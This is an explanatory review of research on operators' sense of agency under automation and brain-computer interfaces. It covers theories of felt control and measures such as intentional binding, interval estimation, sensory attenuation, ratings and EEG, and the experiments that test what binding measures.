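# Measuring operators' sense of agency under automation and brain-computer interfaces

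## Felt control, actual control and why the two are compared

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists have measured it since the 1990s, mostly in people who press a key and hear a tone. It interests clinicians because some people with schizophrenia report that an outside force moves their hands. More recently, researchers have also studied people who act through machines, such as pilots who supervise an autopilot or paralysed patients who move a cursor with signals from the brain. The machine does part of the work, and what people feel they did can differ from what they actually did.

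In a flight simulator at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, an operator watches an aircraft follow its route until a second aircraft appears in the way. Software detects the conflict, chooses a new heading and sets it on the autopilot. The operator presses a button to engage the command, the aircraft turns, and a green message reports that the conflict is over. The operator decides whether and when the aircraft turns, but the software chooses the direction, and an operator who pressed the button without reading the display would get the same turn. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) assessed felt control by asking people to rate their own part in the manoeuvre. The ratings were lower when the software chose the heading than when people chose it themselves.

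### Feeling in control and having control

Actual control is the degree to which the outcome depends on what the operator decides and does, whatever the operator feels. One can test it without asking the operator anything, by changing the decision and seeing whether the outcome changes. Causal responsibility is a weaker condition, which requires only that the operator's act was one of the causes. Moral responsibility concerns whether others may fairly blame or praise the operator, and it depends on further facts, such as what the operator knew and could have done instead.

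Suppose the software computes its heading from a faulty radar track and the turn causes a collision. The operator who pressed the button helped cause the collision but had little control over the direction of the turn, and may deserve no blame. Most people would blame a supervisor who slept while an autopilot flew into a hillside, because the supervisor did nothing.

People's sense of agency can greatly exceed their actual control. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, gives the example of "placebo buttons". He cites a survey which found that most buttons at pedestrian crossings in New York do nothing because timers change the lights. The people who press them rarely notice. He also describes a group of St. Louis cab drivers, observed by a sociologist in the 1960s, who threw dice hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Moore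 also sees a benefit in this readiness to feel control over hidden mechanisms, because it helps people extend their agency to new tools, such as a keyboard, where they can't see the steps between key and letter.

People can also feel less control than they have. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) gives the examples of table-turning and Ouija boards, where people produce the movements themselves but feel that they don't.

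Writers on the subject often move quickly from the feeling of agency to responsibility. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) calls a reliable sense of agency essential for attributing causal, moral and legal responsibility. This is plausible as psychology, since people who feel that they didn't do something will be slow to accept responsibility for it. But the same review reports that people who act under coercive orders feel less agency, and few would accept that weaker feeling alone as an excuse.

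### Feeling of agency and judgement of agency

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, separate a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The feeling is a pre-reflective, automatic sense, without concepts, of whether one is the agent. The judgement is a belief about who acted, which people form from the feeling together with what they know about the situation, their background beliefs and social norms. The two can differ. If someone alone in a room presses a switch and something unexpected happens, the surprise weakens the feeling of agency, but the person will probably still conclude that they caused it, because nobody else is there.

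The distinction affects how researchers measure agency. A question such as "how much control did you have?" asks for a judgement. The feeling itself is faint, and *From action intentions to action effects* (2014) points out that people notice agency mainly when it fails. Researchers who want to measure the feeling therefore look for indirect signs, such as intentional binding, a shortening of the judged time between a voluntary action and its effect. Researchers disagree about whether intentional binding reflects a feeling of agency at all.

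Pagliari and colleagues split the experience differently, into the senses of intending an action, initiating it and controlling its course. A person can feel sure of having started something and feel no control over what followed. An operator who only presses "engage" may well feel this way, and a rating of how far they "caused" the manoeuvre could measure their sense of initiation when an engineer wants to know about control.

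Agency also differs from ownership, the sense that the moving body is one's own. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed motor cortex of conscious patients and produced complex movements that looked voluntary. The patients knew the arm that moved was their own, but said that Penfield had "pulled" the action out of them (as cited in Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012, *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*).

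### Three accounts of where the feeling comes from

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. A person has a goal, such as turning on a lamp, and the motor system works out a command for the muscles. A copy of that command, the efference copy, goes to a "forward model", which predicts what the person should shortly see and feel. When the feedback arrives, the brain compares it with the prediction. A match produces a sense of agency, while a mismatch marks the event as somebody else's doing. The same comparison explains why people can't tickle themselves. In an experiment that Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues recount, participants moved their left hand to touch their own right palm, and a robot delayed the touch. The touch grew more ticklish as the delay rose from zero to 300 milliseconds.

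*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) challenges the model. In two experiments with sixteen participants each, people made a quick pen stroke towards a target on a screen, with their arm under a cloak and the cursor invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. If the brain compares feedback with a prediction from the motor command, people who missed should feel less responsible for a green target than for a red one. Instead, they felt more responsible for green targets, and the stroke's actual accuracy made almost no difference, even for misses of up to 120 pixels. Schreiner and colleagues conclude that the brain compares feedback directly with the goal and needs no prediction.

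That conclusion may be too strong. Schreiner and colleagues asked for ratings, which are judgements, so the comparator could still govern the pre-reflective feeling of agency. They also had no direct report of whether participants noticed their errors. Finally, a green target marked a success as well as an achieved goal, and Schreiner and colleagues concede that they can't rule out people's tendency to take credit for successes as an explanation. Whichever explanation is right, the result makes it harder to use ratings as evidence of control.

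Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation holds that people feel they have willed an event when three conditions are met: a thought about the event comes just before it (priority), the thought fits the event (consistency), and no other cause is apparent (exclusivity). The thought need not be the real cause. Wegner and Wheatley give the example of someone who looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and sees it move. After a few repetitions, that person would feel that they were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people come to feel they move their own limbs in much the same way. They expect the feeling to be strongest when the thought comes a few seconds ahead, and a plan made days before to contribute little unless it comes back to mind at the moment of action. An operator who carefully programs a system on Monday might thus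 feel little agency over what it does on Thursday, despite having had a great deal of control.

In the best-known demonstration, participants have no actual control. For *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had participants stand before a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock, while a helper behind them reached forward so that the helper's arms appeared where theirs would be. The helper followed 26 recorded instructions, such as giving the OK sign. Participants who heard each instruction through headphones rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Previewing the movements therefore increased felt agency over another person's arms, but the effect was modest, and even the higher rating was below the middle of the scale.

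Wegner concluded that the experience of will is an inference the mind makes about itself and is no guide to what caused the action. He also held that the experience remains important in moral life. The philosopher Nahmias (2002) replied that these two claims conflict, because the theory, if true, would threaten people's conception of themselves as free and responsible. One can accept the narrower finding that the experience is fallible without settling that dispute.

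Cue integration combines the two approaches. According to Synofzik and colleagues, the brain draws on motor predictions, sensory feedback, prior thoughts and beliefs about the situation, and weights each cue by its reliability. In the perception research from which they take the idea, the weight of a cue is proportional to one divided by its variance:

*w*ᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

Suppose a motor prediction has a variance of 1 and a visual cue has a variance of 4. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the prediction's variance rises to 16, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. Motor predictions usually dominate because they are fast and precise. When they fail, people rely on the other cues.

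Synofzik and colleagues describe a direct test in which participants pressed a key and then saw an arrow, after a prime that either matched the arrow or didn't. When the key predicted the arrow's direction 75 per cent of the time, the prime had no effect on how strongly people judged that their action had caused the arrow. When the key predicted the direction only 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, the prime did affect the judgement. Schreiner and colleagues object that the framework is hard to refute, because a defender can explain any contrary result by saying that the comparator's weight had dropped to zero. In 2013 Synofzik and colleagues themselves called the evidence limited and preliminary.

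### When a machine takes over part of the action

Engineers use "level of automation" to mean how many of the steps of a task (detecting, deciding, implementing, triggering) a machine performs. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues compared four levels in their simulator. Even at the level they named "full operator control", the software detected conflicts.

| Level | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages the command |
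|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Machine | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Machine | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Operator |
| Full automatic control | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Higher levels of automation lead to the well-known out-of-the-loop performance problem. Operators who mostly supervise are slower to notice failures, understand less of what the system is doing and struggle to take over when it breaks down. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as warnings. The usual explanations are failing vigilance, too much trust in the machine and a poor grasp of the current situation. Some researchers hypothesise that a weakened sense of agency also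 contributes. Pagliari and colleagues call it a potential mediator and say that the mechanisms remain poorly understood.

The problem concerns actual control, meaning whether the operator can step in and change the outcome. An operator who is visibly participating may still lack it. Pagliari and colleagues describe a driving study in which the car's reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but drivers still failed to prevent a crash into an object ahead.

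According to the comparator model, how much the feeling of agency falls as automation rises depends largely on whether the machine disturbs the link between command and feedback. An autopilot that turns the aircraft promptly after every button press gives operators the feedback they expect, so they should lose little feeling of agency even though the software picked the heading. A long lag should reduce the feeling more, and so should a system that overrides the stick halfway through a turn. Under full automation, the operator issues no motor command, so there is nothing to compare with the feedback and the feeling should disappear.

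Wegner's conditions, by contrast, imply effects in both directions. The software is an obvious rival cause, which weakens exclusivity, and if its proposal appears before the operator has thought of anything, it weakens priority too. Yet a proposal on a screen also gives the operator a matching thought just before the event, much as the headphones did in the mirror experiment, and that should raise felt agency. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

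If people integrate cues to judge their agency, operators should rely on the cues still available to them under automation, including the display and the result. Felt agency could then rise with success even when the machine produced that success. Schreiner and colleagues cite experiments in which participants steered a dot towards a target while a computer blocked their wrong keypresses. The participants had less control over the dot but reported more agency.

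Even a cue that is irrelevant to the task can increase felt agency. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle, and were told that on some trials it would stop regardless of the key. It did so on 86 per cent of trials, and on half of those the circle flashed white at the keypress. Participants reported more agency over the stopping when the circle flashed, although the keypress had not stopped it.

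### When a brain-computer interface removes bodily feedback

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull and turns it into commands for a device. For example, the user might imagine squeezing their right hand, and an algorithm called the decoder classifies the signal to move a cursor or a robotic arm. The decoder is usually trained on earlier recordings from the same person. The user doesn't need to contract any muscles, so they may get no feedback about the movement from their joints and skin, and they learn what happened mainly by looking.

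The decoder also makes mistakes. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) discusses the same problem in speech and gesture recognition, where the computer has to infer what the user meant. Designers can improve accuracy by allowing more processing time, but this delays the response. Both errors and delays reduce actual control over the device, because the outcome depends less closely on what the user intends.

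Under the comparator model, a BCI user should feel clearly less agency than someone pressing a key, and should feel more as the decoder improves. The user lacks much of the feedback that an ordinary movement supplies, and the rest is often late or wrong. It is also unclear what prediction the brain makes when someone imagines a movement without performing it.

The theory of apparent mental causation suggests nearly the opposite. A BCI user is like the person under the tree, except that the user's thought really does cause the movement. The thought comes before the movement and matches it, and the user may see no other cause. Felt agency could therefore be strong without any bodily feedback, but it should be just as strong if the experimenter secretly moved the cursor at the right moment.

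Under cue integration, the user gives more weight to vision and to beliefs about the device, which should make felt agency easier to alter. A study of ordinary movement gives some support for this. Primes altered the judged interval between a movement and its effect, most strongly when the movement was passive and the brain had no motor prediction. Synofzik and colleagues, who discuss the study, warn that the shorter intervals may reflect a general tendency to bind events together in time that isn't specific to agency.

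### Meaningful human control and the appeal of a measure

Meaningful human control is the requirement, debated chiefly for weapons, that people keep enough control over a system to answer for what it does. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where an operator approves whatever the machine proposes. Philosophers have tried to make the requirement precise by asking whether the system responds to human reasons and whether its behaviour can be traced to a person who understands it. Governments have agreed on less, producing overlapping lists of non-binding principles through a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and a 2023 United States declaration (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*).

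It is hard to show in practice that an operator meets such a standard, because a log records that somebody pressed a button at a certain time but not whether they weighed the decision. Pilots have complained for decades that automation reduces them to "button pushers". A measure that distinguished engaged operators from those who just press buttons would be very useful, especially if it came from time judgements and didn't depend on asking people who have an interest in the answer. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind with civil aviation in mind. They wrote that passengers hope the pilot feels in personal control of the aircraft, and their method offered a way to check whether the pilot does.

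Checking whether the pilot feels in control, however, tests only the feeling. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues also proposed Wegner's three conditions as a way to "artificially modulate the feeling of control" in operators of highly automated systems. That may be worth doing for a designer who wants to keep a bored supervisor attentive, though Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control raise obvious ethical questions. Someone who must certify a weapon system has reason to distrust the score, because a flash at each keypress might raise it without returning any of the decision to the operator. The measure would help only if it rose and fell with actual control, and Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgements of agency often fail to follow actual control when it is unclear who acted.

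## How the sense of agency is measured

No instrument records the feeling of control directly, so researchers either ask people about it (an explicit measure) or infer it from a judgement about something else, usually a time or a loudness (an implicit measure). Neither kind measures actual control, which the experimenter sets in advance in the laboratory by deciding whether a keypress will produce a tone. The experimenter then looks at how the participant's answers change.

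### The clock method

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, reported intentional binding after an experiment with a clock on a computer screen. The clock has one hand, which circles the face every 2,560 milliseconds, more than twenty times as fast as an ordinary second hand. Participants start it with their left hand, wait for at least one full turn, and press a key with their right index finger whenever they like. They must not pick a clock position in advance. The hand keeps moving for another 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. After it stops, they type in where it was when they pressed the key. Psychologists usually call this a Libet clock, after Benjamin Libet, who used it in the 1980s to time people's intentions to move. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, trace it to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology.

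In each block of 40 trials, participants report the time of only one event, either a keypress or a tone. In the baseline blocks, that event occurs alone, so participants either press the key and nothing follows, or hear a tone they did not cause. In the operant blocks, the keypress causes a tone 250 milliseconds later. Participants report the time of the keypress in one operant block and the time of the tone in another.

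To compare this with an unintended movement, Haggard and colleagues held a magnetic coil over the motor cortex and sent a pulse that made the participant's right hand twitch. Participants judged when the twitch occurred, first on its own and then with a tone 250 milliseconds after it. In another block, they judged when that tone occurred. As a control, the researchers also delivered pulses over another part of the brain, where the coil clicked but caused no movement. Nine people completed all ten blocks in a single session.

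The calculation takes two subtractions:

judgement error = reported time − actual time

shift = mean error in the operant block − mean error in the baseline block

A positive shift means that the event seemed later than it did alone. Binding therefore appears as a positive shift for the action and a negative one for the tone. These are the paper's means, in milliseconds:

| Event judged | Error in baseline block | Error in operant block | Shift |
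|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary keypress | +6 | +21 | +15 |
| Tone after keypress | +15 | −31 | −46 |
| Forced twitch | +83 | +56 | −27 |
| Tone after twitch | +15 | +46 | +31 |

The perceived interval equals the real delay plus the tone's shift minus the action's shift. After a voluntary keypress, this gives 250 − 46 − 15 = 189 milliseconds, which is 61 shorter than the real delay. After a forced twitch, it gives 250 + 31 + 27 = 308 milliseconds, which is 58 longer. With the harmless click, the interval hardly changed, at 249 milliseconds. Haggard and colleagues speculate that the mind perceives events as further apart in time when the person's own agency can't plausibly have linked them.

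This result depends heavily on the baseline. If one uses only the errors from the operant blocks, the perceived interval is 198 milliseconds after a keypress and 240 after a twitch. The forced movement would then also seem to shorten the interval slightly, and the gap between the two conditions would fall from 119 milliseconds to 42. The baseline makes this much difference mostly because people report a twitch very late, by 83 milliseconds, even when no tone follows it.

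Clock reports can be biased in other ways. Han and colleagues describe how people remember a moving hand as further along than it was, and how they report later times when the hand moves faster. A keypress also lasts more than 200 milliseconds, and people differ in which moment they treat as the time of the press. Subtracting the baseline removes any bias that is equal in both blocks, but not one that changes when a second event is added to the trial, as some researchers suspect attention does.

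The answers are also noisy. In the 2002 experiment, one person's reports had standard deviations of 57 to 89 milliseconds from trial to trial. With 40 trials per block, the standard error of a single person's action shift is about 14 milliseconds, nearly as large as the average shift of 15. The method therefore detects binding much more easily in a group than in one operator.

In a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, twelve new participants judged only when the tone occurred, which was 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds after the keypress. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone's perceived time shifted towards the action by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds respectively. When the delays were mixed, only the shortest still produced binding, of 32 milliseconds. Binding measured with the clock seems to need an effect that comes soon and at a predictable time. The 97-millisecond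 shift is twice what the first experiment found at the same delay, which is a reason not to treat any one figure as the normal size of the effect.

Later studies often reverse the sign of the tone's shift and add it to the action's shift to get a "composite" score, which would be 61 milliseconds here. *Beyond the “urge to move”* attaches caveats to this practice. One reason for caution is that studies have found the two shifts to be uncorrelated, so the sum may combine separate processes. The reports within each block are consistent enough. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* gives reliabilities between 0.76 and 0.84, where 0.70 counts as acceptable. But binding is a difference between blocks, and a difference is usually less reliable than the two scores it is calculated from.

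### Judging the interval directly

People can't watch the clock and a radar display at once. In *Action selection conflict and intentional binding*, by Vastano, Ambrosini and colleagues, 28 volunteers had to look at a picture of a hand, so they estimated the delay between their action and a tone instead. A number on the screen showed which finger to lift, while the pictured hand lifted either the same finger or another one. The tone followed after 300, 400 or 500 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay by moving a pointer along a scale from 100 to 900 milliseconds. They had first been trained to tell a gap of 100 milliseconds from one of 900, and were told that the delay varied at random over that whole range. Each participant made 240 estimates, 80 in each of three conditions. Intervals seemed shorter when the pictured finger matched their own.

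In magnitude estimation, a method closely related to direct interval estimation, participants give a number in proportion to how long the interval seemed. Humphreys and Buehner (2009) used it for delays of more than a second in *Magnitude estimation reveals temporal binding at super-second intervals*. Berberian and colleagues cite another experiment by the same pair that found binding at up to four seconds.

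In interval reproduction, participants reproduce a delay instead of estimating it in numbers. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, had 78 people press a key and hear a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds later. The participants then held down the space bar for as long as the interval had seemed to last. In the comparison condition, the computer played two tones and participants reproduced the interval between them. They produced shorter intervals after their own keypresses, and this difference grew with the delay, whereas binding measured with the clock method faded as the delay grew.

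*Temporal binding past the Libet clock* examines an auditory timer, which also frees the eyes. Participants hear a sequence of letters and use it instead of a clock hand to say when something happened. Han and colleagues report that this method produced binding in most of the four experiments that first used it.

Operator studies mostly use interval estimates, for practical reasons. Machines often take longer to respond than the clock method allows, and Berberian and colleagues argue that a timescale of a few hundred milliseconds doesn't suit aviation. They also wanted a measure that could register degrees of control, whereas most earlier work had compared fully voluntary with fully involuntary movement. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, add that estimates are less work for participants and can be used in tasks with continuous action. However, an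 estimate doesn't show whether the perceived time of the action shifted, that of the effect shifted, or both did.

Many of these studies also leave out the baseline. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, participants underestimated intervals by an average of 205 milliseconds when they acted and 164 milliseconds in control trials, so only the 41-millisecond difference is evidence of binding. Without the control trials, a reader might have taken all 205 milliseconds as a sign of agency.

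A simulator study that compares levels of automation only with one another can rank them by strength of binding, but it can't show that any one level produced binding at all. If interval estimates rise as the machine takes over more of the task, binding has presumably weakened. The study must also use the same delays at every level, because people tend to overestimate the shortest intervals in a set and underestimate the longest, regardless of their sense of agency.

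People also use the millisecond scale very differently, and some researchers deal with this by converting estimates to z-scores within each person:

*z* = (estimate − that person's mean) / that person's standard deviation

Suppose one operator's estimates average 300 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50, and another's average 700 with a standard deviation of 200. The first gives 275 under manual control and 325 under automation, while the second gives 600 and 800. In standard deviations from each operator's mean, both pairs become −0.5 and +0.5, so the second operator's larger numbers no longer dominate the average. However, the conversion sets every operator's mean to zero, which removes any difference in overall agency between the two. It also discards the size of the effect in milliseconds and can magnify trivial differences when an operator gives almost the same answer every time.

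Estimation and reproduction may not be interchangeable. *Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) compared them online, using seven delays from 200 to 2,600 milliseconds and expressing each answer as a percentage of the true interval. Some participants pressed a key and saw an effect, while others watched a pictured hand press the key instead. People who reproduced the 200-millisecond delay made it much too long, probably because starting and stopping a movement takes time. Estimates were too short at both ends of the range and too long in the middle. Estimates differed between acting and watching at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 milliseconds, while reproductions differed only at 200 milliseconds.

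Those differences were also in the opposite direction from the one expected, as people who only watched gave the shorter judgements. Silver and colleagues attribute this to their comparison condition, in which the pictured hand pressed instantly, whereas a real finger takes time to move. They also excluded 74 of their 210 participants. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about binding itself. The disagreement between the methods is more troubling, although Silver and colleagues accept that a better comparison condition might have affected one method more than the other.

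Siebertz and Jansen (2022), in *Diverging implicit measurement of sense of agency using interval estimation and Libet clock*, tested the same students with both methods, in samples of 46 and 36. They found moderate evidence that the two binding scores were uncorrelated. A person who shows strong binding on the clock may therefore show little in interval estimates, and evidence that the clock is a valid measure does not by itself validate interval estimates in a simulator study.

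### Sensory attenuation

People perceive the effects of their own actions as weaker than the same effects from another source. This is called sensory attenuation, and a familiar example is that people can't tickle themselves. Most laboratory experiments on it use sounds.

Dewey and Knoblich's participants first pressed a key 50 times, and each press produced a tone 50 milliseconds later. In the test they pressed the key, heard the tone, and about a second later heard another. They then said which was louder. The computer adjusted the second tone from trial to trial until participants chose each tone about half the time. In the comparison trials the computer played the first tone itself, after a dot on the screen had warned that it was coming. If people hear their own tone as quieter, a softer second tone will match it:

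attenuation = matching loudness for the computer's tone − matching loudness for one's own tone

The task took 120 trials, and over the whole sample the difference between the two kinds of tone was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The difference appeared only in people who had done the interval task first, and Dewey and Knoblich couldn't identify why, although their abstract counts the result as a replication. Wen and colleagues regard attenuation as robust in general, but they point out that it weakens as the delay between action and effect grows, then levels off at about 200 milliseconds, so it can't distinguish a short lag from a long one in a machine that responds more slowly than that.

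### Ratings and questionnaires

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants about it. After each trial or block, they may answer a yes-or-no question ("did you control the object?") or give a number, often from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9. Alternatively, they sort trials into those they controlled, those somebody else controlled and those in between. A rating takes seconds and requires no assumption about how agency affects the perception of time.

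Wen and colleagues warn that when people notice several experimental conditions, they tend to rate their sense of agency differently in each, even if it was the same in all of them. In many experiments with delayed feedback, ratings fall steadily as the delay grows, although participants still perceive that they caused the feedback. An operator who works through four plainly different levels of automation could easily give each level a different rating for the same reason.

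*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* adds that demand characteristics (participants' guesses about what the experimenter hopes to find) can influence explicit reports. According to *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, alertness and the mental and physical demands of the task also affect these reports. Automation usually changes those demands, so a lower rating might come from boredom.

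What a rating measures depends on how the question is worded. Dewey and Knoblich asked, "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" This question is about causing the tones, not controlling them. Other experimenters ask people how responsible they were for the outcome. This is closer to what a court or an accident inquiry would want to know, but people may base their answers on their role. A captain might claim full responsibility for a landing that the autopilot flew, because captains are accountable for their aircraft.

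The Sense of Agency Scale is a questionnaire about people's general beliefs in their own agency, with separate scores for positive and negative beliefs. Researchers have adapted it to other languages, including a French version validated in *Measuring the Sense of Agency*. Because the scale measures a trait and its scores remain stable over months, it can't show whether a new cockpit display has made a pilot feel less in control. It could show whether two groups of pilots differed before an experiment began. The scale also can't substitute for temporal binding, since *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no correlation between the two measures in patients or in healthy controls.

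### Signals from the brain

All the measures above require an answer from the participant. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, does not, so researchers have looked for EEG signals that change with the sense of agency.

Two candidate measures are brief brain waves that follow an event: the N1, which is negative and comes after about 100 milliseconds, and the P3 or P300, which is positive and comes after about 300. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which both were smaller when people had a sense of agency over the event, perhaps because the brain had already predicted it. Yet Vastano and colleagues found a larger P300 in the condition with stronger binding. The two findings needn't conflict, because the smaller waves followed the effect of an action, while Vastano and colleagues measured the response to the number and the pictured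 hand that came before it. But the size of a P300 is of little use as a measure of agency unless one knows which event produced it. The choice of wave also matters, since Dewey and Knoblich describe an experiment in which the N1 shrank for tones that matched what participants had learned to expect, while a different wave, the P3a, varied with their ratings.

When someone steers a car, one event follows another so quickly that these waves overlap. Wen and colleagues suggest using the alpha-mu rhythm instead, an oscillation at roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second that weakens during movement when people feel in control. It also weakens when they prepare a movement or concentrate on something. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) use the same weakening to decode what the user wants to do, so in a BCI study it would be hard to tell whether the rhythm weakened because the user felt in control or because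 they had formed a clear command.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment can show that a signal changes when people have a sense of agency, but the same signal may change for many other reasons. Its appearance in an operator therefore does not by itself prove that the operator has a sense of agency. Wen and colleagues describe EEG research on agency as still in its infancy.

### What each measure demands

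The trial numbers below are examples from Haggard and colleagues (clock), Vastano and colleagues (interval estimation and EEG), and Dewey and Knoblich (reproduction and attenuation). Other studies use more or fewer trials.

| Measure | What the researcher records | Trials | Does it interrupt the task? | Can it follow continuous action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Reported times of action and effect | 160 for one kind of action, over four blocks | Yes, and participants must watch the clock | No |
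| Interval or magnitude estimation | A number for the delay | 80 per condition | Yes, after each effect judged | Partly, by sampling single events |
| Interval reproduction | The length of a keypress, or the gap between two | 90 per condition, over three delays | Yes, after each effect judged | Partly, by sampling single events |
| Sensory attenuation | The loudness at which two tones seem equal | 60 per condition, after 50 practice presses | Yes | No |
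| Control or responsibility rating | A number or a category | One answer per trial or block | Briefly, unless it waits until the end | Only in retrospect |
| Sense of Agency Scale | Agreement with general statements | None | No | No |
| EEG waves after an event | Size of the N1 or P3 | 80 per condition | No | No, because the waves overlap |
| EEG alpha-mu rhythm | Strength of the rhythm over time | Not fixed, since recording is continuous | No | Yes |

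## What intentional binding measures: the validation experiments

Researchers who use binding as an implicit measure assume that a shorter judged interval means a stronger sense of agency. This assumption holds only if binding depends on something specific to voluntary action. Haggard and colleagues had reason to think so in 2002, because the perceived time of a tone shifted towards a keypress and away from a magnetically forced twitch. But the two movements differ in predictability as well as intention, since people know when they are about to press a key but are surprised by a twitch. Many later experimenters left out the forced movement and compared a keypress with a sound from a loudspeaker, which removes the intention, the movement and often the impression of a cause at once.

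Psychologists disagree about what shortens the perceived interval between an action and its outcome. If intention does, an unintended keypress should not shorten it. If believing that one event caused the other is enough, a machine's keypress should shorten it as much as a person's own. Others suspect the procedure, because movement, prediction and attention also affect how people judge time.

### A machine that presses the key

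Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, had volunteers press a button at the moment they expected a light to flash. The flash came 500, 900 or 1,300 milliseconds after a warning event, and the delay stayed the same within each block so that people could learn it. In the baseline condition, the warning was another light that didn't cause the flash. In the self-causal condition, participants pressed a button that triggered the flash. In the machine-causal condition, a lever on a separate machine pressed that button. Buehner told participants that a random number generator inside the machine determined when the lever moved, but a hidden remote control operated it, and none of them guessed this.

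The 46 participants responded 27 milliseconds before the flash when they triggered it themselves, 36 milliseconds before it when the machine triggered it, and 6 milliseconds after it when a light gave the warning. The contrast between the two causal conditions and the light baseline accounted for a fifth of the relevant variance (partial eta squared = 0.20). Response times didn't differ reliably between the self-triggered and machine-triggered conditions.

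Participants had switched the machine on before each trial, so they might have felt some agency over what it did. Buehner therefore repeated the experiment with 40 people and added a similar starting press to the other conditions. They responded 29 milliseconds early after their own press, 45 milliseconds early after the machine's and 11 milliseconds early after the light. The contrast had a partial eta squared of 0.13.

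Buehner bases his explanation on David Hume's observation that causes and their effects usually occur close together. Because people's sense of time is imprecise, they can reasonably perceive two events as closer together than the raw timing suggests when they believe that one caused the other, whether the cause was a finger or a lever. Buehner also cites earlier work with Humphreys in which intentional actions produced no binding when they had no causal effect. He concludes that "intentional binding" is the wrong name.

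The experiments are good evidence that a belief in causation makes people expect an effect sooner. However, participants never judged how long an interval had seemed, and Buehner didn't measure how much agency they felt. Applying the result to interval estimates requires assuming that early anticipation and short estimates come from the same process.

The causal account also has to explain why the forced twitch pushed the tone away. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an answer. According to this model, people who take an action to be the cause of a tone shift the perceived gap towards the delay they expect between the two, whether or not they intended the action:

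perceived time of tone − perceived time of action ≈ expected delay

A single expected delay can't explain how the perceived gaps changed in Haggard and colleagues' data. At baseline, people judged a keypress and its tone to be 259 milliseconds apart, but a twitch and its tone only 182 apart, because they perceived the twitch late. An expected delay of, say, 220 milliseconds would shorten the first gap and lengthen the second, without any role for intention. The gaps did change in those directions, but the keypress gap fell to 198 milliseconds and the twitch gap rose to 240, so both went past 220.

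### A virtual hand that moves by itself

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to remove the action while keeping nearly everything else the same. One of them describes the set-up in a NeuroBanter blog post of the same name (2019). Volunteers wore a headset that showed a virtual hand and a button. In the active condition, the virtual hand followed their real hand's movement and pressed the button, while a stimulator on their finger simulated touch. In the "fake" condition, they kept still and watched the virtual hand make a recorded press, with the same touch on the finger. In the "no-hand" condition, the button went down by itself. A tone followed in every condition, and volunteers estimated the delay.

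Interval estimates were shorter in the active and fake conditions than in the no-hand condition, and a Bayesian analysis supported there being no difference between active and fake. In a follow-up, people reported more agency over the button and tone when they had really moved, so felt agency changed even though binding didn't. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that linking binding to agency requires showing an effect beyond what causation alone produces.

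Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to replicate this result and couldn't. In three experiments with 26 participants each, they used delays of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds. They suspected that Suzuki and colleagues had missed a difference because people's estimates drift towards the middle of the delays they have heard, so they kept the delay constant for a run of trials in the first experiment and mixed the delays in the second, as Suzuki and colleagues had. The third also replayed recordings of each participant's own hand movements in the fake condition, which made it the closest replication.

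In all three experiments, estimates were shorter in the active condition than in the fake condition, by 64, 36 and 32 milliseconds (Cohen's *d* = 1.06, 0.61 and 0.53). Here, *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences. The third experiment provided moderate evidence of a difference, with a Bayes factor of 4.1, which means the data were about four times as likely if the conditions differed as if they didn't.

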